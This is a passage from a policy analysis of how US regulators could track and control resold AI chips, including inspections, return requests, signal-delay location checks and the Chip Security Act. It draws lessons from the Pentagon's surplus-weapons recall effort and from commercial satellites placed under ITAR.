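CNAS used 10,000 chips as its example of a large training cluster. BIS's November rule sets a much lower threshold, under which 758 H100s are enough to make a data centre's service to Chinese companies "significant". To detect the loss of 758 chips from a stock of 3.56 million, IFP's worldwide count, BIS would need about 10,800 inspections every six months, or 21,600 a year. That is many more than it would need to detect the loss of 10,000 chips, but the full-scale programme in the 2023 paper could handle 30,000 inspections a year at a cost of $10–12 million.

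The formula does not depend on how many times a chip has been sold, as long as BIS can reach its present owner. Honest mistakes in the registry are a bigger difficulty. If 5 per cent of the entries named an out-of-date owner, the listed owners could not produce about 11 chips in a sample of 229 for innocent reasons, and only about two because smugglers had taken them. BIS would have to investigate all 13 to find the smuggled ones, so smuggling would be harder to detect if honest sellers neglected the registry.

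### Papers, visits and cameras

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year. The table below shows how they rate the methods for checking a chip's location. The last column adds what each method would need once a chip has been resold.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access to the owner's site | What it needs after a resale |
|---|---|---|---|
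| Document checks | Low | Not invasive | Records from every later seller |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | The new address and permission to enter |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up | Cameras at the new site |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | The new owner's cooperation |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | The present owner's name |
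| Location check by signal delay | High | Not invasive | A chip that is running and connected |

In a document check, the checker takes a random sample of chips and follows each one through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records, from the manufacturer to the data centre. Certification schemes trace sustainable commodities in a similar way. Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to work only against people with low or moderate skill at concealment. They would not extend it to indirect sales, so it does little to track used chips after resale.

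An inspector who visits a data centre can compare the serial numbers of the chips there with a list of those that should be there. This works equally well however many times the chips have been resold, if the inspector knows which building to visit and the owner and the local government allow it. Even without a list, an inspector can notice that a company's building is too small to hold the huge number of chips the company has supposedly received.

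Visits are expensive, though, and BIS makes few of them. In 2021 it carried out about 1,000 end-use checks for all the goods it controls, about a tenth of them before granting a licence.

Inspectors can also be wrong about what they see. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, inspectors who visited a site were deceived. Prosecutors would have to prove these allegations in court. If they are true, the "high" rating for on-site inspection depends heavily on how well the inspectors are trained. A serial number on a label is weaker evidence than the chip's own cryptographic identity, which an inspector can check while the chip is running. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen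 and the cryptographic check as confirmation.

Checking chips by video costs less than visiting in person. Fixed cameras can watch a server room continuously, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions. Fixed cameras suit chips that stay in one place, because when the owner sells a server, the cameras stay in the old building and the buyer needs a new set. A walkthrough needs no installation, so it is easier to arrange with a second or third owner.

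The history of nuclear inspection shows the risk of relying on any of these alone. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting particular facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to draw on a wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors who visited only registered owners would similarly miss chips that had dropped out of the registry.

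### Asking for the chip back

Under a return request, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check it and send it back. The deadline is meant to be too short for the owner to fetch the chip from a country where it is not allowed.

Data centres routinely replace failed chips, so the sampling programme should add little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. That is nine in every 2,000, and the programme would add one more. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. CNAS put the running cost at $200 a chip, on top of about $10.8 million a year for staff, equipment and a stock of spares.

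The figures fit an older server with eight separate chips better than the newest racks, in which 72 chips share a liquid cooling system. Removing one chip from such a rack would probably interrupt more work.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the method. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, who wrote the CSET report, judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise said that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria, and that mail-in inspections fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, but they also want secure storage and specially trained staff at each receiving office. They would start with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Their rating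 may be right for a well-run office in Singapore but too generous for an embassy with no staff assigned to the task.

BIS can send a return request to a chip's current owner only if the registry records each resale. Suppose a small company in Bangkok buys a server from a bankrupt cloud company and nobody tells BIS. The request goes to the bankrupt company, and the deadline passes without an answer. If the sale is on record, the request goes to the Bangkok company, which needs to know in advance that American officials might ask it to return one of its chips within two days. A good time to tell the company would be when the sale is registered.

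### Timing a chip's reply

A signal-delay check limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Many recent AI chips contain a unique secret key that they can use to prove their identity. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that only the holder of the key can answer, and measures how long the answer takes.

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal made a round trip, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, since ordinary network delays could also explain it. Using several landmarks narrows down the area where the chip could be.

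*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that manufacturers could add location checks fairly cheaply through software alone. Avellar and Grunewald use its cost figures of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the software built into the chip) and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. Researchers have already built a rudimentary location check for the H100.

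CSET's group also prefers this method. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did. Still, CSET warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that it believes have had too little attention, and treats it mainly as a source of leads for investigators. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a capable adversary could defeat it. To make that harder, they recommend more landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry of locations.

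The key is inside the chip, so it passes to each new owner with the hardware. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur can therefore identify the same H100 after three sales. In this respect, a signal-delay check is the closest technical equivalent to ITAR status, which also stays with the object and needs no new promise from the buyer.

But the check stops working around the time of a sale, because a chip can respond only when it is installed, powered and connected to a network. When a server is sold, the owner switches it off, a broker stores it, and a carrier takes it to the buyer. During those weeks or months, BIS could not tell whether the chip was in a warehouse in Penang or on its way to China. BIS could set a time limit for a sold chip to come back online, but a short limit would produce many false alarms and a long one would give smugglers more time.

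Many chips may be in storage. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. If that is right, landmark servers could not have found them, though customs records or a visit to the warehouses might have.

Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who owns or uses it. If a company in Kuala Lumpur sells a server to another across the street, the reply time hardly changes. It doesn't change if the owner rents the server to a customer in Beijing, either. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, makes this objection using the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or helping an intermediary with ties to China train a model.

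The objection is right about what a location can prove, but the check is still useful. A reply from Shenzhen would be strong evidence of diversion, whoever owned the chip. For chips that stay in Singapore, BIS would have to combine the location with other information. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective. They also propose stricter checks on buyers' identities before a sale. Those checks cannot show what the buyer does later, so each reseller would have to repeat them.

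### NVIDIA's software and older chips

NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing software that uses communication delays with its own servers to locate chips. The location feature was to appear first on its Blackwell chips, and the company initially made its fleet-management software optional. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

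NVIDIA can make its own customers accept this because they want more chips. It has less power over a company that buys used servers from one of those customers. Such a company has no contract with NVIDIA, just as later buyers of Lexmark's cartridges had none with Lexmark. NVIDIA could tell its customers to impose the same requirement on their buyers, but it would depend on them to do so.

The Megaspeed case shows that a manufacturer's decision not to sell to a company may achieve little after the first sale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that other NVIDIA customers kept supplying it. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers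 sold to.

Millions of chips are already in use without location checks. The H100 prototype suggests that an update could add the checks to many of them. But someone has to install the update, and the holder of a smuggled server has no reason to. For chip models that can't take the update, inspections or return requests would have to replace location checks.

Resale would be a convenient time to bring older chips into the system. Many transfers in Malaysia and Singapore now need a BIS licence, and BIS could make the update a condition of granting one. This would not reach chips that their owners never sell or sell only inside the United States.

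### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That version would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised text in March 2026.

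The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". This would cover a resale from one Malaysian company to another or from Malaysia to Thailand, but not a sale from Virginia to Texas. The wording does not distinguish between new and used chips, so an H100 first sold in 2023 would apparently need a mechanism at its next transfer abroad.

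The mechanism could be a signal-delay check, or a periodic audit or inventory at the end user's approved destination. Audits and inventories don't require a mechanism in the chip, so they could cover older chips, but an audit would show only that a resold chip had gone, not where it went. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the word "periodic" because owners can prepare for an inspection they expect. The Commerce Department could address this by ordering some visits at short notice.

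Commerce would also have a year to write a rule on reporting chips whose mechanisms fail to confirm that they have not been diverted. After a third sale, it matters a great deal whether the original exporter, the latest seller or the current owner has to make that report, because the exporter may not know who the current owner is. Commerce could avoid this problem by adopting CSET's recommendation of a single responsible body in the rule.

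According to Rehman, section 6(c) of the Act would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a registry of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. The drafters may have thought a registry unnecessary because the bill's main aim is to detect diversion to particular countries, and a location check can show that a chip is not in China without showing who owns it. But to investigate a chip that has stopped responding, BIS would want to know whom to ask.

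The deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version, which gave Commerce 180 days for the basic requirement. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more to require them. If the bill becomes law this month, the basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones in about 2030.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral source,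 but NVIDIA's decision two weeks later to require its own tracking software makes his account easier to believe.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. He had not signalled support for them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 5 December it had not passed this one, and the wording on resale could still change.

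### What a million reports would cost

BIS would have to pay for any registry out of a small budget. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. That is about twice the agency's 2023 budget, judging by CNAS's statement that $10–12 million was roughly 5 per cent of that budget. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full $450 million would not close the gap in resources, so they want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

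The Pentagon's surplus certificates give a rough idea of the cost of paperwork. Each takes an official about 15 minutes, at $56.52 an hour. If recording the transfer of one chip took as long, a million transfers a year would cost:

1,000,000 × 0.25 hours × $56.52 = $14.13 million

That is 250,000 hours, or about 120 full-time jobs. The hourly wage doesn't cover the cost of offices, managers and software. CNAS assumed a full cost of $300,000 a year for each official, which would bring the total to about $36 million, or 8 per cent of the requested budget.

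A million transfers a year is high, about 24 times the Pentagon's 42,000 annual certificates. More than a quarter of the chips in IFP's count would have to change hands each year, and few owners are selling at that rate during the current shortage.

BIS would also have no reason to handle each chip separately, since most are sold in servers of eight. It could even require reports only for bulk transfers. CNAS suggests possibly exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as they remain a small part of the market. Nobody has published the sizes of second-hand sales, so this example assumes that 80 per cent of the million chips are sold in lots of more than eight, averaging 200 chips per lot.

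| What needs a report | Reports a year | Official hours | Wages only | Full cost of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | $14.1 million | $36 million |
| Every server of eight | 125,000 | 31,250 | $1.8 million | $4.5 million |
| Only lots of more than eight | 4,000 | 1,000 | $57,000 | $144,000 |

Under these assumptions, reporting only bulk transfers would cut the work by more than 99 per cent and still cover four-fifths of the chips. The result is sensitive to the average lot size. If lots averaged 20 chips instead of 200, there would be 40,000 reports, and the full cost would be about $1.4 million.

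Fifteen minutes is enough to record a buyer's name but not to find out who owns the buyer. With only 4,000 reports, BIS could spend ten hours on each. That would take about 19 officials and cost $5.8 million a year, less than a sixth of the cost of spending fifteen minutes on every chip.

The exemption would leave 200,000 chips a year without a report, about 264 times BIS's threshold for a data centre. Since Chinese middlemen already combine small purchases into large orders, some of those chips could end up in one cluster. BIS could reduce this risk by counting a buyer's purchases over a year instead of looking at each sale, but sellers would not know what the buyer had bought elsewhere. Signal-delay checks would help more, because they are automatic and cost about the same per chip whether it is sold alone or in a lot of 200. BIS could therefore excuse small sellers from the paperwork and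 still require their chips to respond to the checks once they were running again.

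## What lasting control costs, and who pays

The fourth premise of the argument from surplus arms is that controlling used AI chips is worth the cost. A registry would use only a small share of BIS's budget, so most of the cost would fall on the people who own, buy and make chips. Such costs are well documented in two arms control cases. Around 2001 the Pentagon sought power over weapons it had already sold, and in 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under ITAR.

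### The attempt to recall surplus weapons

In 1998 Congress told the Defense Department to draft a law on recovering significant military equipment that the department had released without proper demilitarization. According to the Congressional Research Service, the draft became Section 1062 of the defence bill that the Senate passed in October 2001.

Section 1062 would have made it unlawful to possess significant military equipment that the Pentagon once owned, unless somebody had demilitarized it to the Pentagon's standards or the holder had specific legal authority to keep it. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2001), the Attorney General could order the holder to demilitarize the item, have somebody else do it, or send it back. If the holder did nothing, a court could issue a warrant to seize it. A collector who had lawfully bought an intact armoured car at a Pentagon auction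 in 1975 could have become an offender by keeping it.

To explain why it wanted this power, the Pentagon told the Congressional Research Service that museums had moved, traded and sold equipment without permission, and that the Justice Department had declined to act on suspected cases because it lacked clear authority. The Defense Science Board's panel had also rated private museums as the largest source of leakage.

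Collectors, veterans' groups and pilots objected. Phil Boyer, president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), accepted that the section had a valid military purpose but thought its definition of significant military equipment was so broad that owners might have to destroy historic aircraft. He offered to help write a narrower version. The Pentagon's demilitarization manager replied that the definition was broad but clear, and that removing an attack aircraft's guns did not stop a later owner from fitting new ones.

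A letter to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, dated 25 March 2002 and prepared for members of Congress to sign, argued that it was unfair to burden "law-abiding citizens after sale" with the consequences of the Pentagon's own coding errors. The reason given in the text AOPA published was that the Pentagon could already demilitarize equipment before selling it.

The objectors won when House and Senate negotiators dropped Section 1062 from the final bill, as they had dropped a similar proposal the year before. The administration tried again in 2003, and AOPA reported that it had again helped keep the proposal out of the defence bills.

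Congress passed a narrower law in 2011. Section 2790 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets officials seize Pentagon property that was improperly disposed of, and exempts many museum pieces and collectors' displays. For significant military equipment, it covers disposals as far back as 2002, but only if they broke the rules "in effect at the time". A buyer therefore risks losing the item if the Pentagon made a mistake in selling it, but not merely because the Pentagon later adopted a stricter policy.

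The three main texts also differ on who would pay. The earliest, S. 1155, appears in *The Bill, S.1155, S1416*, a post by Legal ResearcherTony (2001) on a forum for owners of old military aircraft.

| Text | What a lawful buyer would pay or receive |
|---|---|
| S. 1155 (2001) | Pays for demilitarization, unless the government takes the item back and does the work |
| Section 1062 (2001) | Pays nothing, and gets back either the demilitarized item or its purchase price |
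| Section 2790 (2011) | Receives the market value if the item is too dangerous to return |

Under Section 1062, someone who bought a wrecked aircraft for $20,000 and spent $300,000 restoring it would have been refunded the $20,000 purchase price rather than the aircraft's market value. However, the section also required the Pentagon to write rules ensuring just compensation for any property taken.

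### Chip owners who bought under older rules

Section 1062 would have let the government correct its past mistakes and impose new standards on past buyers, while the 2011 law covers only the mistakes. Changes to the chip rules mostly impose new standards on people who did nothing wrong.

Suppose a Malaysian company with European customers bought 2,000 H100s in 2024, when it didn't need a licence. Under the November 2026 rule, it now needs one to sell them to another Malaysian company. The company is better off than the collector with the armoured car would have been, because it can keep using its chips and apply for permission to sell them. But if BIS refuses, nobody compensates it for the lost sale.

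How unfair this is depends partly on what the company could have expected. A buyer of A100s in 2021 had little reason to foresee any of these rules. By 2024 BIS had tightened its chip controls twice, and a careful buyer would have allowed for more changes. But that argument has limits, because a government could use it to excuse any new burden by pointing out how often it had changed the rules before.

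Exempting every chip sold before a certain date would be the simplest way to protect past buyers, but it could leave the 3.56 million chips that IFP counted uncontrolled. The Chip Security Act would be a reasonable compromise, because an owner who just kept an old chip would not have to do anything.

Recalling chips would be far more expensive. If the government followed the 2011 law and paid market value, at the bottom of Barkr's price range for an H100 the bill would be:

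3.56 million × $25,000 = $89 billion

That is almost 200 times the 2027 budget request for BIS. Many of the chips are also outside the United States, where American officials cannot simply seize them.

### Commercial satellites under ITAR

In 1999 Congress moved satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, amid worries that American companies were helping China improve its rockets. Even ordinary television satellites became defence articles. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to Commerce's rules, the EAR. This is a fairly direct test of regulating a civilian product as a defence article, although it mainly concerned new satellites, not used ones.

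After the move, American satellite manufacturers' share of the world market fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 41 per cent in 2005, according to industry figures in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008). The timing alone does not prove that ITAR was responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported that an industry study blamed the new rules, while the State Department said regulation was not the only cause and also pointed to stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites.

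Estimates of the lost sales vary widely. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a government survey in which space companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of ITAR licensing problems. That was about 1 per cent of the American space industry's revenue but 17 per cent of its foreign sales. The Space Review, an online magazine, put satellite makers' losses since 1999 at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion, based partly on conversations with executives. The Aerospace Industries Association, which was lobbying for looser rules, estimated $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*.

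The survey probably missed some losses, because a company cannot report a lost sale if the foreign customer never asked it for a quote. The lobby's figure is more doubtful, because it works out at about $2 billion a year, more than three times the survey's annual average, even though the survey covered the whole space industry.

ITAR also gave foreign manufacturers a selling point. Under the see-through rule, one American defence article in a European satellite could make the whole satellite subject to American approval. The French company Alcatel announced in the early 2000s that it would build an "ITAR-free" satellite without such parts. Its market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2004. Some of that growth may have had other causes, because the comparison starts before satellites came under ITAR.

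Other foreign companies learned to make components they had previously bought from Americans. One example is the star tracker, a device that works out which way a satellite is pointing. An industry figure named Fleeter told Satellite Today that "nobody would have developed their own star tracker" if the United States had been a more open supplier. A company that has designed its own part has little reason to stop making it when American law changes. In Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR possibly tough for U.S. satellite industry* (2011), William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, called the lost market share permanent.

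American satellite makers probably lost a significant amount of business because of ITAR, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from those of other causes. The satellite case is a strong argument against moving AI chips to the Munitions List, but a weaker one against tracking them under the EAR, the system to which most satellites returned.

### Will buyers turn to non-American chips?

A data centre in Thailand that expects trouble reselling its NVIDIA chips has a reason to consider another supplier. But avoiding American rules is much harder with chips than it was with satellites. Alcatel had to replace certain parts in its satellites. Under the foreign direct product rule, the maker of an "EAR-free" AI chip would also need to replace American design software and factory equipment.

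Demand for American chips also remains strong. Buyers in China have been offering several times the American price for B300 servers, which they would be unlikely to do if they had a good substitute. But today's prices are weak evidence of what the market will be like in ten years, and export controls may encourage Chinese companies to develop a substitute.

The lost sales could also do more strategic harm than they did with satellites, where the competitor, Alcatel, was from an allied country. If Thai and Brazilian data centres stopped buying from NVIDIA, some of their money would probably go to Chinese chipmakers, which could use it to improve the kind of chips that American controls are meant to keep from China. The best way to limit this risk is to make lawful resale quick and predictable, so that honest buyers abroad have little to gain from switching.

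### Foreign governments

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticised BIS for not setting out its evidence against each of the five countries in the November rule.

Singapore's government responded to the rule by calling the country a "trusted international business hub" and saying it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). It is still studying the rule, which could end the region's data-centre boom, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports. Malaysia has even more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. But it has told its data centres to comply, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply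 with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026).

So far, the friction has not led either government to refuse cooperation. BIS should still care about it, because inspectors need local permission to enter a data centre in Johor, and only local authorities can raid a warehouse there. BIS could offer to take a country off the list once it keeps its own records of chip sales and shares them. That would give the five governments something in return for their help, and it would be fairer than keeping them on the list permanently.

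### Resale value and loans

Controls on resale lower the value of a chip by reducing the number of possible buyers and delaying the sale. There seems to be no good public estimate of the size of this effect, but the cost of delay is easy to illustrate. Suppose a lender in Singapore seizes H100s from a bankrupt cloud company, and a licence to sell them takes 90 days. If the chips sit idle, at the March 2026 rental price each one forgoes:

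$2.35 × 24 × 90 ≈ $5,100

That is about a fifth of the price of a $25,000 chip. A lender who expected such a delay would lend less against the chips or charge more interest, so even borrowers who never default would bear some of the cost. Smaller cloud companies would probably suffer most, because they have fewer other assets to offer as security.

The lender could avoid much of this loss by keeping the servers running until the sale. BIS could also approve a list of buyers in advance, which would let lenders sell quickly in a bankruptcy. A sale inside the United States needs no licence, so American lenders with American collateral should notice little difference unless Congress also requires domestic registration.

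A good registry might even raise the value of some used chips. Under General Prohibition Ten, a company that learns its servers were smuggled may have to stop using them. A buyer would therefore pay more for a server with a clean record in the registry.

Owners also deserve no sympathy for some of the value they lose. If an owner could get a higher price only because the chips would end up with a barred buyer, the control is meant to remove that premium.

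### Small buyers and trusted owners

Paperwork costs more per chip on small purchases. If checking the rules and filing a report cost $5,000 per sale, a cloud company buying 200 chips would pay $25 a chip, while a university buying one eight-chip server would pay $625 a chip. The university is also less likely to employ an export lawyer, and if it were asked to send one chip to an embassy, it would lose an eighth of its server's chips.

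Exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as CNAS suggested, would remove most of this burden, and automatic location checks could catch some smugglers who used the exemption.

Another approach is to exempt trusted owners. The November rule's exception for American-owned buyers already does this crudely, but nationality is a poor measure of trust. Hao Global, which pleaded guilty to smuggling, was based near Houston. The exception also excludes an honest Thai university, however carefully it looks after its chips.

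Basing the exemption on an owner's record would be better. An owner that had passed several inspections and reported its past sales could face fewer checks and get faster licences, wherever its headquarters were. BIS's programme for validated data centres works somewhat like this, but its inventory logs and twice-yearly reports are too much for a university with one server, so a simpler version for small institutions would help.

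### Working hardware destroyed

Strict controls can lead people to destroy things unnecessarily. The Defense Science Board's panel found that the Pentagon had destroyed some property it could have sold. The 2002 letter to Rumsfeld complained that staff were overreacting to past mistakes by destroying harmless items of historical value.

Private owners would have less reason to overreact while their chips remain valuable, and are unlikely to shred a $25,000 H100 to avoid $625 of paperwork. They are more likely to do so later, when an ageing chip is worth a few hundred dollars to a school or small laboratory but the paperwork costs more than that. By then the chip may also matter much less for security. Either raising the TPP threshold in time or exempting small lots would prevent most of this waste.

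### Privacy and security

Location checks have drawn the sharpest objections. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that some technology policy experts argued tracking would raise major privacy concerns among customers and could lead to more intrusive controls inside chips.

The loss of privacy depends on what the government collects. A signal-delay check reveals a chip's rough location but not the work it is doing. A registry is more sensitive, because it would show how much computing power each company had, which competitors would like to know. Congress could require BIS to keep these records confidential, as the State Department generally must with arms licence applications. Location checks would be more troubling in people's homes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that the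 proposed law could cover some high-end consumer graphics cards. Exempting those cards would protect most private individuals, though a few of the cards would probably end up in Chinese servers.

The security objection is that any mechanism built for the government could also help hackers. NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, warned that hidden controls would undermine trust in American technology. He and *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the American government a way to read protected communications. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

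The comparison is only partly fair, because Clipper was designed to let officials read people's messages, whereas a location check only requires the chip to answer a challenge. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that signal-delay checks require neither a backdoor nor a kill switch (a feature for disabling a chip remotely). In its view, NVIDIA's underlying worry is that foreign customers will lose trust in its products. That worry is reasonable even if the engineering is sound, because a customer in Jakarta cannot easily confirm what an update from an American company does.

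The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill of the same name and states that it "explicitly forbids" the backdoors, kill switches and spyware that people fear. But the passage it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, and does not ban those mechanisms. Congress could answer much of the objection by adding a ban and letting independent researchers examine the software.

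Leading members of both parties on the House committee on China have backed location checks. In *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, told Reuters that the necessary technology already existed. In 2025 NVIDIA rejected comparisons with phone-finding features, noting that those were optional, but it has since weakened its case by deciding to make its own tracking software compulsory for some foreign customers.
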